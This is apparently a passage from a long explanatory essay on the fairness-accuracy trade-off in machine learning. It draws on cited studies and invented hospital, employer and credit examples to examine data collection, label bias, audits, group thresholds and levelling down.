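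If the designer doesn't know how the features vary, equal samples from each group minimise the additional part of the loss. The more the groups' best models differ, the closer her samples should be to an equal split, even if she cares mainly about one group.

The hospital can collect more records from one group without giving that group more influence, provided it weights the groups as it intended, whatever their sample sizes. If it instead counted each record equally and had 400 Red records and 100 Blue ones, the shared slope would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and the Blue error would rise from 1.25 to 1.64.

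Real records differ in price, and some improve a model much more than others. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion et al., 2022) proposes spending the budget in small steps. At each step, the designer uses recent results to estimate the performance gain per dollar from another batch of each group's records, then buys from the group with the largest weighted gain. This is provably the best plan if returns diminish and records from one group don't change the value of records from another, as when each group has its own model.

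They illustrate the problem with a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. An image of country 1, 3 or 4 has full value for its own country, while an image of country 2 has half that value for country 2. Any image has 30% of full value for each of the other countries. Higher scores are better.

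| Plan | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Worst country first | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The last plan buys no images of countries 2 and 3. Country 2 still does better than under equal numbers, because the money buys more images in total. But the difference between the best and worst countries widens from 2.8 to 8.2. Cai and colleagues leave the weights to the designer and warn that penalising gaps directly can lead to levelling down. They suggest adding up the logarithms of the scores instead, which favours weaker groups but never ranks one plan above another that is better for everyone.

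*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) proposes a method closer to the third plan, which finds the groups that are harder to predict and draws more records from them to help the worst-off group. Cai and colleagues show that sampling the worst-off group first can waste a sampling budget. They simulated genetic risk scores for people of European and African descent, with a separate model for each group, and measured the average health benefit per person. Going from 500 to 5,000 records raised the benefit from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European group and from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African group. Because the European group had the lower benefit, sampling the worst-off group first used the whole budget on that group, even though more records helped the African group more.

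The simulation's settings produced that ranking, and the real pattern is often the reverse. People of European ancestry make up 78% of participants in genome-wide studies and people of African ancestry 2%, and many genetic scores work worse for people of African descent. Still, for any group with a high error, more records won't help much if the group's learning curve has flattened.

### Records from another source

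A hospital that has used all its own patients' records can add records from other hospitals. Features may relate to outcomes differently in those records, so training on them can bring the model closer to the frontier for a population other than the hospital's own patients.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data, and tested the models on 400 of the first hospital's patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

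| Patients | Best added source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

Three ways of choosing a source proved unreliable: picking the one with the largest share of the target group, the most patients from that group, or the patients most like the hospital's own. Accuracy tended to improve when the added records brought a group's share of positive predictions closer to its base rate. This link is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 20% of a group in which 10% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The hospital needs the group's actual outcomes to make this comparison, so it works better for checking borrowed data than for choosing it.

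Some of the apparent harm is probably due to chance. At one hospital, almost every added source lowered accuracy for patients recorded as Other, while overall accuracy rose. This group made up 132 of the hospital's 2,456 patients, so a test sample of 400 would contain about 21 of them. One changed prediction would then move the group's accuracy by almost 5 points.

Shen, Raji and Chen found similar swings in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024). When they added data from the three hospitals their selection method ranked best, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 0.329 to 0.050 at one hospital but rose from 0.198 to 0.448 at another. They think small samples probably caused the increase.

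*When More is Less* (2023) found that adding records from the test hospital to another hospital's training data lowered performance for the worst-off group in 43% of cases. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations. For example, if an illness is more common at one hospital, a model trained on data from both can treat signs of that hospital as signs of the illness. Before keeping another hospital's records in its training data, a hospital should therefore check how they affect the model's performance on each group of its own patients.

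### What a new feature changes

In Liang and colleagues' example, a signal is always right for group r but right only 60% of the time for group b. A million more records would let the designer estimate the 60% more precisely but would not raise it. Suppose a new feature is combined with the old signal into a single yes-or-no signal that is right 90% of the time for group b. The table shows overall error for groups of equal size.

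| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 20% | 5% |
| Group-aware, equal errors | 40% | 10% |
| Group-blind, equal errors | 50% | 50% |
| Group-blind, gap of at most 10 points | 42.5% | 5% |

A group-aware designer now gives up 5 points of accuracy to equalise the errors, down from 20. A group-blind designer still has to ignore the signal to equalise them exactly, and because the signal is now better, she gives up 45 points instead of 30.

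If she can accept a gap of 10 points, the new feature helps her a lot. Before, she could follow the signal for only a quarter of people and had to toss a coin for the rest, which gave errors of 37.5% and 47.5%. Now she can follow it for everyone. An analyst who looked only at the accuracy lost by requiring exact equality would wrongly conclude that the feature had made things worse.

It also matters whether the designer receives the new feature separately from the old signal. Suppose the new feature alone is right 90% of the time for each group. A group-blind designer who receives it separately could then follow it and ignore the old signal, which would give both groups an error of 10% and eliminate the gap.

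Credit scores are a real example of a signal that works better for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic data. They tested how well a widely used score ranked mortgage applicants by default risk. To include rejected applicants, they looked at defaults on other loans, such as car loans. The score's AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

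To find out why, they built their own models from up to 219 credit report variables. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally narrowed the difference much. Thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of accounts together explained about half of it. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

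Some new variables don't help. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often don't record, and the difference didn't change. The unexplained half lay mostly among people who had never defaulted. Some of it may be a real difference in predictability, because recessions affect the earnings of minority and low-income workers more, which could make their first defaults harder to predict.

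Using a model of mortgage lending, they estimate that equally precise scores would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half. They did not test this by collecting better information, which may be hard to get. A thin credit file grows only when someone lends to its owner, so people whom lenders refuse remain hard to assess.

### What collection costs

Each additional record usually reduces error by less than the one before. On the hospital's learning curve for Red patients, at an invented price of $50 a record, the first 4-point reduction in error would cost $15,000 and the next 3 points would cost $480,000.

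A new feature also has a running cost, because the hospital would have to give the new blood test to every future patient whose treatment the algorithm decides, whereas it pays for a training record only once. Chen and colleagues advise estimating how useful a feature is before collecting a large sample, so the hospital could start with a pilot.

Cai and colleagues count time and effort as part of the model builder's budget, but collecting data also burdens the people who provide it. Suppose a town has 9,000 Blue residents and 1,000 Red ones. A sample of 500 from each group would include half of all Red residents and fewer than 6% of Blue ones. Red residents would be far more likely to spend time on tests and to have sensitive details in the hospital's database, where members of a small group are also easier to identify. If both groups share a model, some of the benefit from Red residents'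 data would go to Blue patients.

People must also be free to refuse, and refusals affect the data. If Red residents who distrust the hospital stay away, the new records will cover only those who trust it and may distort the model's predictions, as records from another hospital can. If patients can decline the blood test, some results will be missing, perhaps mostly for Red patients.

The hospital can weigh these costs against the mistakes the test would prevent. With groups of equal size and the best rule for each group, the test would lower overall error from 17.5% to 11.5%, which is 6 fewer wrong decisions per hundred patients. If the hospital requires equal errors, it would lower overall error from 27% to 15%, or 12 fewer per hundred. At $30 a test, avoiding each mistake would cost $500 in the first case and $250 in the second, so the test is worth twice as much to a hospital that requires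 equal errors.

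## When the labels are wrong

More records and better features can't repair a frontier computed from wrong labels, which are the outcomes recorded in the data. The accuracy on its vertical axis is the share of decisions that match those labels. The labels may be biased, meaning that their errors depend on a person's group. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) describes the usual model of label bias, in which some process systematically flips the correct labels of people in certain groups.

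### A constraint that only looks costly

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on 1,000 past trainees, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group passed an entry test. Of those who passed, 80% became good workers, and of those who failed, 20% did. The employer knows who became a good worker only from supervisors' ratings. The supervisors rated everyone in group A correctly, but gave poor ratings to a random half of group B's good workers.

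Of the 100 people in group B who passed, 80 became good workers but only 40 have a good rating. A model that can use group membership and is trained to match the ratings will therefore reject everyone in group B. Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of well-rated people from each group. Under that constraint, it matches the ratings best by accepting everyone who passed.

| | No constraint: accept only group A's passers | Equal opportunity: accept all passers |
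|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the ratings | 79% | 77% |
| True accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| Error according to the ratings (A, B) | 20%, 25% | 20%, 35% |
| True error (A, B) | 20%, 50% | 20%, 20% |

The constraint lowers measured accuracy by 2 points but raises true accuracy by 6. With correct labels, the employer would see no trade-off, because accepting all passers is both the most accurate rule and perfectly fair.

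The error gap is even more misleading. Measured against the ratings, accepting all passers is less accurate than the other rule and has a larger gap, 15 points compared with 5, so an analyst would discard it as dominated. Its true gap is zero, while the other rule's is 30 points. A plot that uses demographic parity has a correct fairness axis, since selection rates don't depend on labels, but its accuracy axis is still wrong.

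### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint has this effect. They model two kinds of bias against group B:

- **Under-representation.** Each positive example from group B stays in the training data with probability β₊, and each negative one with probability β₋.
- **Labelling bias.** Labellers then record each remaining positive example from group B as negative with probability ν.

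In the employer's case, both β₊ and β₋ are 1 and ν is 0.5. The theory assumes unlimited data, correct records for group A, and a model that can use or infer group membership. It also assumes that the best rule for each group accepts the same share of people and is wrong about any given person with the same probability η, so the groups have equal base rates. The best rules may differ between the groups. If one rule were best for both, as in the employer's case, she could learn it from group A alone.

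With r as group B's share of the population, training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The proof relies on the bias affecting group B's positive examples at random, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged. The best rule therefore still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Under equal opportunity, any other rule that accepts too few or too many people in group B must do the same in group A, where the labels are correct and the mistakes count in full. Measured error changes linearly as the rule moves away from the best one, so only the two extremes can beat it. The first inequality rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out accepting everyone.

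Both inequalities hold for any amount of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. They can fail when group B is larger. Suppose half the trainees belonged to group B and supervisors missed 90% of its good workers. Accepting all passers would then contradict 335 of the 1,000 ratings, while hiring nobody would contradict 275, so under equal opportunity the employer would hire nobody.

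Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with two other methods. Reweighting gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until positives make up the same share of group B as of group A.

| Method | Under-representation of positives | Labelling bias | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best rule, under a condition | Recovers it, under a condition | Recovers it, under the two conditions above |
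| Equalized odds | Recovers it, under the same condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers it | Recovers it | Fails |

Equalized odds fails in the employer's case because it excludes the best rule, which is to accept everyone who passes. That rule seems to give group B a false positive rate of 40%, compared with 20% for group A. Reweighting works in this case if the employer counts each well-rated person in group B three times.

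Reweighting can fail when the two kinds of bias offset each other in the share of positive labels. Suppose group B has 100 positive cases and 300 negative ones, and the features separate them perfectly. If two thirds of the negative cases drop out and labellers mark half of the positive ones as negative, 50 of the remaining 200 records are labelled positive. That is 25%, the same as the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the truly positive cases are still labelled negative, so a learner that accepts all the truly positive cases is no more accurate on these labels than one that rejects them all.

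Demographic parity fails when positive cases are missing, because the best rule then accepts a smaller share of group B's remaining records. With labelling bias, it selects the best rule in the employer's example, since poor ratings don't change how many people passed the test. Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity is inadequate for labelling bias as well is therefore too strong.

The most restrictive assumption is that base rates are equal. If only a quarter of group B had passed, 57% of its good workers would have passed, compared with 80% in group A. Accepting everyone who passed would then violate equal opportunity even with perfect ratings, and the employer would have to use a less accurate rule to satisfy the constraint.

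*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, bias models, data distributions and classes of rule. For equal opportunity, the result holds for any distribution, provided the most accurate rule in the class is fair and robust and the bias parameters meet simple conditions. An analyst therefore still has to know or assume that the most accurate rule is fair before relying on the constraint to find it.

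Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the idea experimentally in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). As *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts, they added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to data, trained several models on it, and scored each against both the biased and the fair labels. They argue that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion, but under selection bias every fairness-aware model failed except a semi-supervised one, which learns from unlabelled as well as labelled examples. Reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias, although Blum and Stangl's theory suggests it should do better.

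Because Wick and co-authors added the bias themselves, they knew the fair labels and could measure true accuracy, which most organisations can't do. Later methods try to correct biased labels during training. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* cites a reweighting method by Jiang and Nachum (2020) and fairness constraints by Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) for labels whose error rates differ between groups.

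### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from the US hospital whose chronic illness data Liang and colleagues analysed. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes of extra help for people with complex needs. The industry estimates that they cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm this hospital used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

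The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

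The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and lower trust in the health system.

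To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated a world with no such gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model might not reach that figure, because the swaps used patients' actual conditions, which are not available to any algorithm in advance.

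The team then trained three models on the same features, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

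The last model is 4.3 points better than the first when judged by illness. But it captures 4.4 points less of the spending, so an analyst who judged these models by cost would conclude that selecting more Black patients made the predictions worse.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, whereas a programme of the same size for the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have been 29.2% Black.

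The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

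The new label, a count of chronic conditions, includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may still understate the needs of patients who see doctors less often. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings are useful here because they supported the same conclusion and depend less on a doctor's judgement.

### When a new feature makes predictions worse

Label bias also complicates the advice to collect better features. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the true outcome.

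Their main example is a model that predicts rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, which no one can fully observe. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences. They are therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model with access to the neighbourhood will correctly raise their predicted risk of rearrest, which makes the prediction a worse estimate of their risk of reoffending.

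The team proves a general result for features that enter the prediction linearly. Leaving out such a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other features, the feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The analyst can calculate the correlation with the label but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra features generally still help.

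Wrong labels can affect how a hospital or court interprets the results of a pilot. A new feature may raise the whole frontier only because it makes the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, easier to predict.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there can be no general trade-off, because the outcome a model predicts is always a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. An employer wants good workers but may train a model to find people like those it hired before. A court wants to know who will commit a crime but has data only on who gets arrested. Cofone cites research in which Black suspects were, on average, more than twice as likely to be arrested as White suspects. If a fairness constraint leads a court to release more Black defendants, some of the releases scored as mistakes may be correct decisions, because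 the label is wrong.

Cofone accepts that a trade-off exists if three conditions hold:

1. The fairness measure doesn't itself include accuracy.
2. The label closely tracks the real target.
3. The label isn't biased.

The third condition is sound, and the employer's example shows why it matters. The first is too strict. Cofone argues that equalized odds and equal opportunity can't conflict with accuracy because both use error rates, but equalizing error rates can raise them. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, where the recorded outcomes are correct, enforcing equal opportunity raised the disadvantaged group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

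The second condition also proves less than Cofone suggests. If a random share q of labels is wrong, regardless of group or true outcome, then

measured accuracy = q + (1 − 2q) × true accuracy

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a rule that truly loses 5 points of accuracy appears to lose 4, so random errors make a real trade-off look smaller without removing it. Only errors that depend on group, outcome or features can make a constraint that improves accuracy appear to reduce it. Cofone acknowledges that even then, a constraint may correct too little or too much.

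Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, direct their criticism at the research itself. They identify four assumptions that papers on the trade-off often leave unstated:

- fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed
- mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness
- researchers can measure both without considering history
- collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy

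Cooper and Abrams object that many papers admit recorded outcomes are noisy or biased, then treat those outcomes as the truth when they measure accuracy. If past discrimination shaped the labels, the curve plots fairness against how closely a model reproduces the results of that discrimination. Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that only fairness needs defending, when one could equally speak of the cost of accuracy.

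They illustrate label bias with Black loan applicants whom lenders wrongly marked as likely to default. The example applies to a model trained on lenders' past judgements. A model trained on repayment data has a separate problem, selective labels.

Cooper and Abrams ask researchers to state such assumptions and test whether their conclusions hold when the assumptions change. They also propose modelling past unfairness explicitly and say they know of no work that does so, although Blum and Stangl had already modelled biased records in some detail. Cooper and Abrams also suggest that researchers may need to abandon the trade-off framing altogether, but this is harder to support because some trade-offs remain even when the labels are right.

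Cofone gives the example of skin cancer. A biopsy gives a reliable diagnosis, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. As with the lender's perfect predictor, demographic parity would force even a perfect model to make mistakes, here missed cancers or needless biopsies, and correcting the labels would not prevent them. Demographic parity does reduce accuracy in this case, so it is sensible to question whether it is the right goal for a diagnosis.

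Cofone calls such cases uncommon. That claim is hard to judge without a count, and it depends on his first condition. When the target is sound and the groups differ in base rates or in how predictable their outcomes are, many common fairness measures can conflict with accuracy.

### What an audit can find that the frontier can't

The employer's ratings fit two histories. In one, the supervisors missed half of group B's good workers. In the other, every rating is right, and only 40% of the people in group B who passed became good workers. Both histories produce the same records, so no analysis of those records alone can show which is true. The frontier is therefore also the same, but equal opportunity raises true accuracy by 6 points in the first history and lowers it by 2 in the second.

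A difference in recorded base rates between groups also doesn't show whether the labels are wrong. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) defines label bias as any dependence between the recorded outcome and a person's group, but it also assumes that the true outcome is unrelated to group. An analyst who can't make that assumption needs evidence from outside the recorded data.

One approach is to find a second measure that is closer to the real target. The health care study provides a model:

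1. Compare the groups' results on the second measure among people with the same score. Black patients were sicker than White patients with equal scores.
2. Check the scores against the original label. Costs matched the scores in both groups, so poor prediction of cost wasn't the cause.
3. Compare the original label among people who are equal on the second measure. Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, which showed that the label was at fault.

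An audit that stopped at the second step would have cleared the algorithm.

The second measure can also come from another source. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite one study that compared drug arrests in Seattle with surveys and direct observation of who was delivering drugs, and another that compared speeding tickets with the movement of mobile phones. The two measures shouldn't share a bias. For example, comparing arrests with convictions will understate bias in arrests if the courts are biased too.

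When no second measure exists, experts can recheck a random sample of labels from each group, without seeing the person's group or the original label. They need to check negative labels as well as positive ones. All of the employer's good ratings are correct, so a review of those alone would find no errors. Of group B's 150 poor ratings, 50 are wrong, and a random sample of 60 would contain about 20 of the wrong ones.

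The employer can also calculate how much label bias it would take to change her decision. Suppose supervisors rated some of group B's good workers as poor at random, whatever their test result. Accepting group B's passers then improves true accuracy if more than half of them are good workers. 40% of them are rated good, so the true share is above half only if supervisors missed more than a fifth of group B's good workers. In that case, more than about 8% of group B's poor ratings would be wrong, and rechecking a sample of 60 would be enough to tell 8% from the actual 33%.

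## What changing the algorithm can and cannot repair

Retraining a model or moving its thresholds can change who gets wrong decisions, and sometimes how many people do, but it adds no information about anyone. In the invented hospital, replacing algorithm A with the best rules for the current records would reduce error by only 2 points for Blue patients and 23 points for Red patients. After that, the hospital can narrow the gap between the groups only by making more mistakes on Blue patients.

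### Which faults a new algorithm can fix

A new algorithm can fix a poorly chosen model, such as one that fits a straight line to a curved pattern. On standard datasets, existing fairness algorithms already come close to the limit, so a new one may offer little improvement.

Changing the algorithm can also repair errors caused by applying one threshold to scores that correspond to different risks in different groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 US adults from a national health survey. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Among people with a score of 1%, about 1.6% of Asian patients and 0.5% of White patients had diabetes.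 With a threshold of 1.5% for everyone, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one they'd be better off without.

A model that also used race and ethnicity didn't make these systematic errors. Separate thresholds on the original scores would have much the same effect if set slightly under 1% for Asian patients and somewhat above 1.9% for White patients. The survey already recorded race and ethnicity, so neither repair needs new data.

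The same survey contains a fault that a new algorithm can't fix. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone, without the survey's blood tests, underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it used race and ethnicity. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to have a diagnosis on record, and no threshold or training method can find the missing cases in those records. A fairness constraint can sometimes offset biased labels, but only under assumptions about how the bias arose. A new algorithm also can't fix weak features or missing entries.

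### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much increasing fairness reduced accuracy in four settings. They worked with government agencies on three and used public data for the fourth.

| Setting | Task | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
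| Johnson County, Kansas | Choose 500 people at risk of returning to jail for mental health outreach | White, Black and Hispanic residents |
| San Jose, California | Choose which of 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect first | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | Choose 10,000 of about 300,000 students for help to stay in school | Students much older than their classmates, and the rest |
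| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | Choose 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools, and the rest |

In each setting, a model ranked the candidates by risk and the programme took those at the top. The team measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who were at risk, and fairness by comparing recall (the true positive rate) across groups. Recall is the share of those at risk who made the list. Before any adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for White residents than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%.

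The team then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next period's. The disparities shrank substantially in all four settings, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point, which is five people on a list of 500. In Kansas, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for White residents than for Black residents, depending on the period, and the adjustment made it nearly equal.

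None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. This is weak evidence on its own because the team had only a few test periods, but the changes were also small, which is more convincing.

A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did worse. It left larger disparities for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of each Kansas cohort. The team suspects that a model can look best on such a small group by luck. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic residents made up more than 20%, the method did about as well as the simpler one.

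### Why the cost was so low

An invented version of the Kansas programme shows how fairness can improve with little loss of accuracy. Suppose 300 White and 300 Black residents are at risk, and the most accurate list of 500 includes 170 of the White residents and 122 of the Black ones. To equalise recall, the county replaces 50 White residents on the list with 50 Black residents. If 25 of those removed and 23 of those added are at risk, the list now includes 145 at-risk people from each group. The county has replaced a tenth of the list, but the programme reaches only two fewer people at risk, and precision falls from 58.4% to 58%.

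Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that such swaps reduce accuracy only slightly when a programme can help only a few people. Near the top of a ranking, people at risk are common on both sides of the threshold, so a small shift changes recall a lot. With a longer list, the threshold falls where fewer people are at risk and has to move further to have the same effect. They also expect a larger loss of accuracy when the features predict much worse for one group. These are hypotheses, and in Kansas the adjustment barely reduced accuracy at any list length they tried.

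*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of people selected, from 1% to 100%, on six datasets and compared lists of the same length with and without a fairness requirement. The table shows the average loss of precision in percentage points.

| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS | 2.6 | 1.4 |
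| Dutch | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Equal opportunity, which requires equal recall, reduced performance only slightly on average, in line with the results from the four programmes. Demographic parity reduced it more on every dataset. On four of the six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the loss was greatest when few people were selected. Goethals and colleagues found it negligible for short lists only when the base rate was much higher than the share selected and the model predicted well. The programme in El Salvador probably met the first condition, since it could help about 3% of students in a country where 15% to 29% dropped out each year.

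Data quality also affected how much accuracy the model lost when it was made fairer. When the team added random noise to everyone's features in the Adult dataset, the loss shrank because the model's performance became more similar across groups. When they added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features, the loss grew, and it grew much faster for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, which then means lowering the other group's recall toward the poor level that the noisy records allow.

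The choice of accuracy measure can also make a loss look smaller. In El Salvador, a one-point fall in precision would mean the programme missed 100 more students at risk, but accuracy across all 300,000 students would fall by less than 0.1 points.

### Clinical models that got worse for every group

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, found that making models fairer often reduced their performance. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission, using records from Stanford's hospitals, a Boston intensive care database and insurance claims for 8 million patients. For 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute (race and ethnicity, sex or age), they added a fairness penalty and tried ten weights for it. They measured performance within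 each group using AUROC and other metrics.

Increasing the weight on equal opportunity or equalized odds penalties lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions. One equal opportunity penalty widened the gap it was meant to close. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects and sometimes did little harm. In Stanford's readmission data, one of them raised AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. However, the test set would have included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so this gain could be due to chance.

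Some of the losses probably came from the method, which used penalties to push the groups' average scores or whole score distributions together. That demands more than equal decisions at one threshold. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with hard constraints. Separate thresholds for each group, like those in the four programmes, don't change the order of patients within a group, so they can't lower any group's AUROC.

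The same three researchers told policymakers in a 2022 Stanford HAI brief, *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction*, that every technical solution to unfairness in clinical models reduces accuracy. Their study doesn't support such a general claim, because it tested only penalties and found exceptions even among those.

Separate thresholds can still do harm when each decision should depend only on what is best for that patient. In the diabetes example, there is no fixed number of screenings to share out. If the risk estimates are accurate for every group, the best threshold is 1.5% for everyone. The table shows how two fairness requirements would change that threshold.

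| Rule | White threshold | Asian threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each patient | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of White and 93% of Asian patients, and misses 1.7% of White and under 0.1% of Asian diabetes cases |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Equal shares of cases missed | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of diabetes cases in each group |

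Both fairness requirements lead to screening White patients who can expect more harm than good from it, and to not screening Asian patients who would probably benefit. On average, both groups are worse off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that common fairness constraints often make groups worse off, including the ones they are meant to protect.

The last rule in the table equalises recall, as the four programmes did. In Kansas, every place taken from one group went to someone in the other, and the people who gained places were about as likely to need them as the people who lost them. In the diabetes example, however, White patients gain nothing when Asian patients lose a screening.

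The harm to each patient may be small, because the rules change decisions only for people fairly close to the best threshold. The argument also assumes that 1.5% is the right threshold for everyone and that using race does no harm in itself. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that race-based estimates could reinforce false beliefs about inherent differences between groups, and that some people may think this outweighs the medical benefit.

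### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that standard fairness methods often level down, harming the better-off group without helping the other. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the groups to have the same recall but doesn't specify a level. A method that also maximises accuracy will change the model's least certain decisions, because changing those reduces accuracy the least. It therefore adds positive decisions in the group with lower recall and removes them in the other.

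In the invented hospital, algorithm A treats 36 of the 40 ill Blue patients and 24 of the 60 ill Red patients. If the hospital equalises recall at 65%, it treats 26 ill Blue patients and 39 ill Red ones. The 15 additional Red patients benefit, but unless treatment places are scarce, the 10 Blue patients lose treatment only to make the two percentages match.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In every result they report, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. Standard reports can hide this because they give only the size of the gap. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group.

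They propose minimum rates instead. The hospital could require recall of at least 65% in each group and then maximise accuracy, which would help Red patients without taking treatment away from Blue ones. It could also close the gap by raising Red recall to 90%, but it would then have to treat many more Red patients who are probably healthy.

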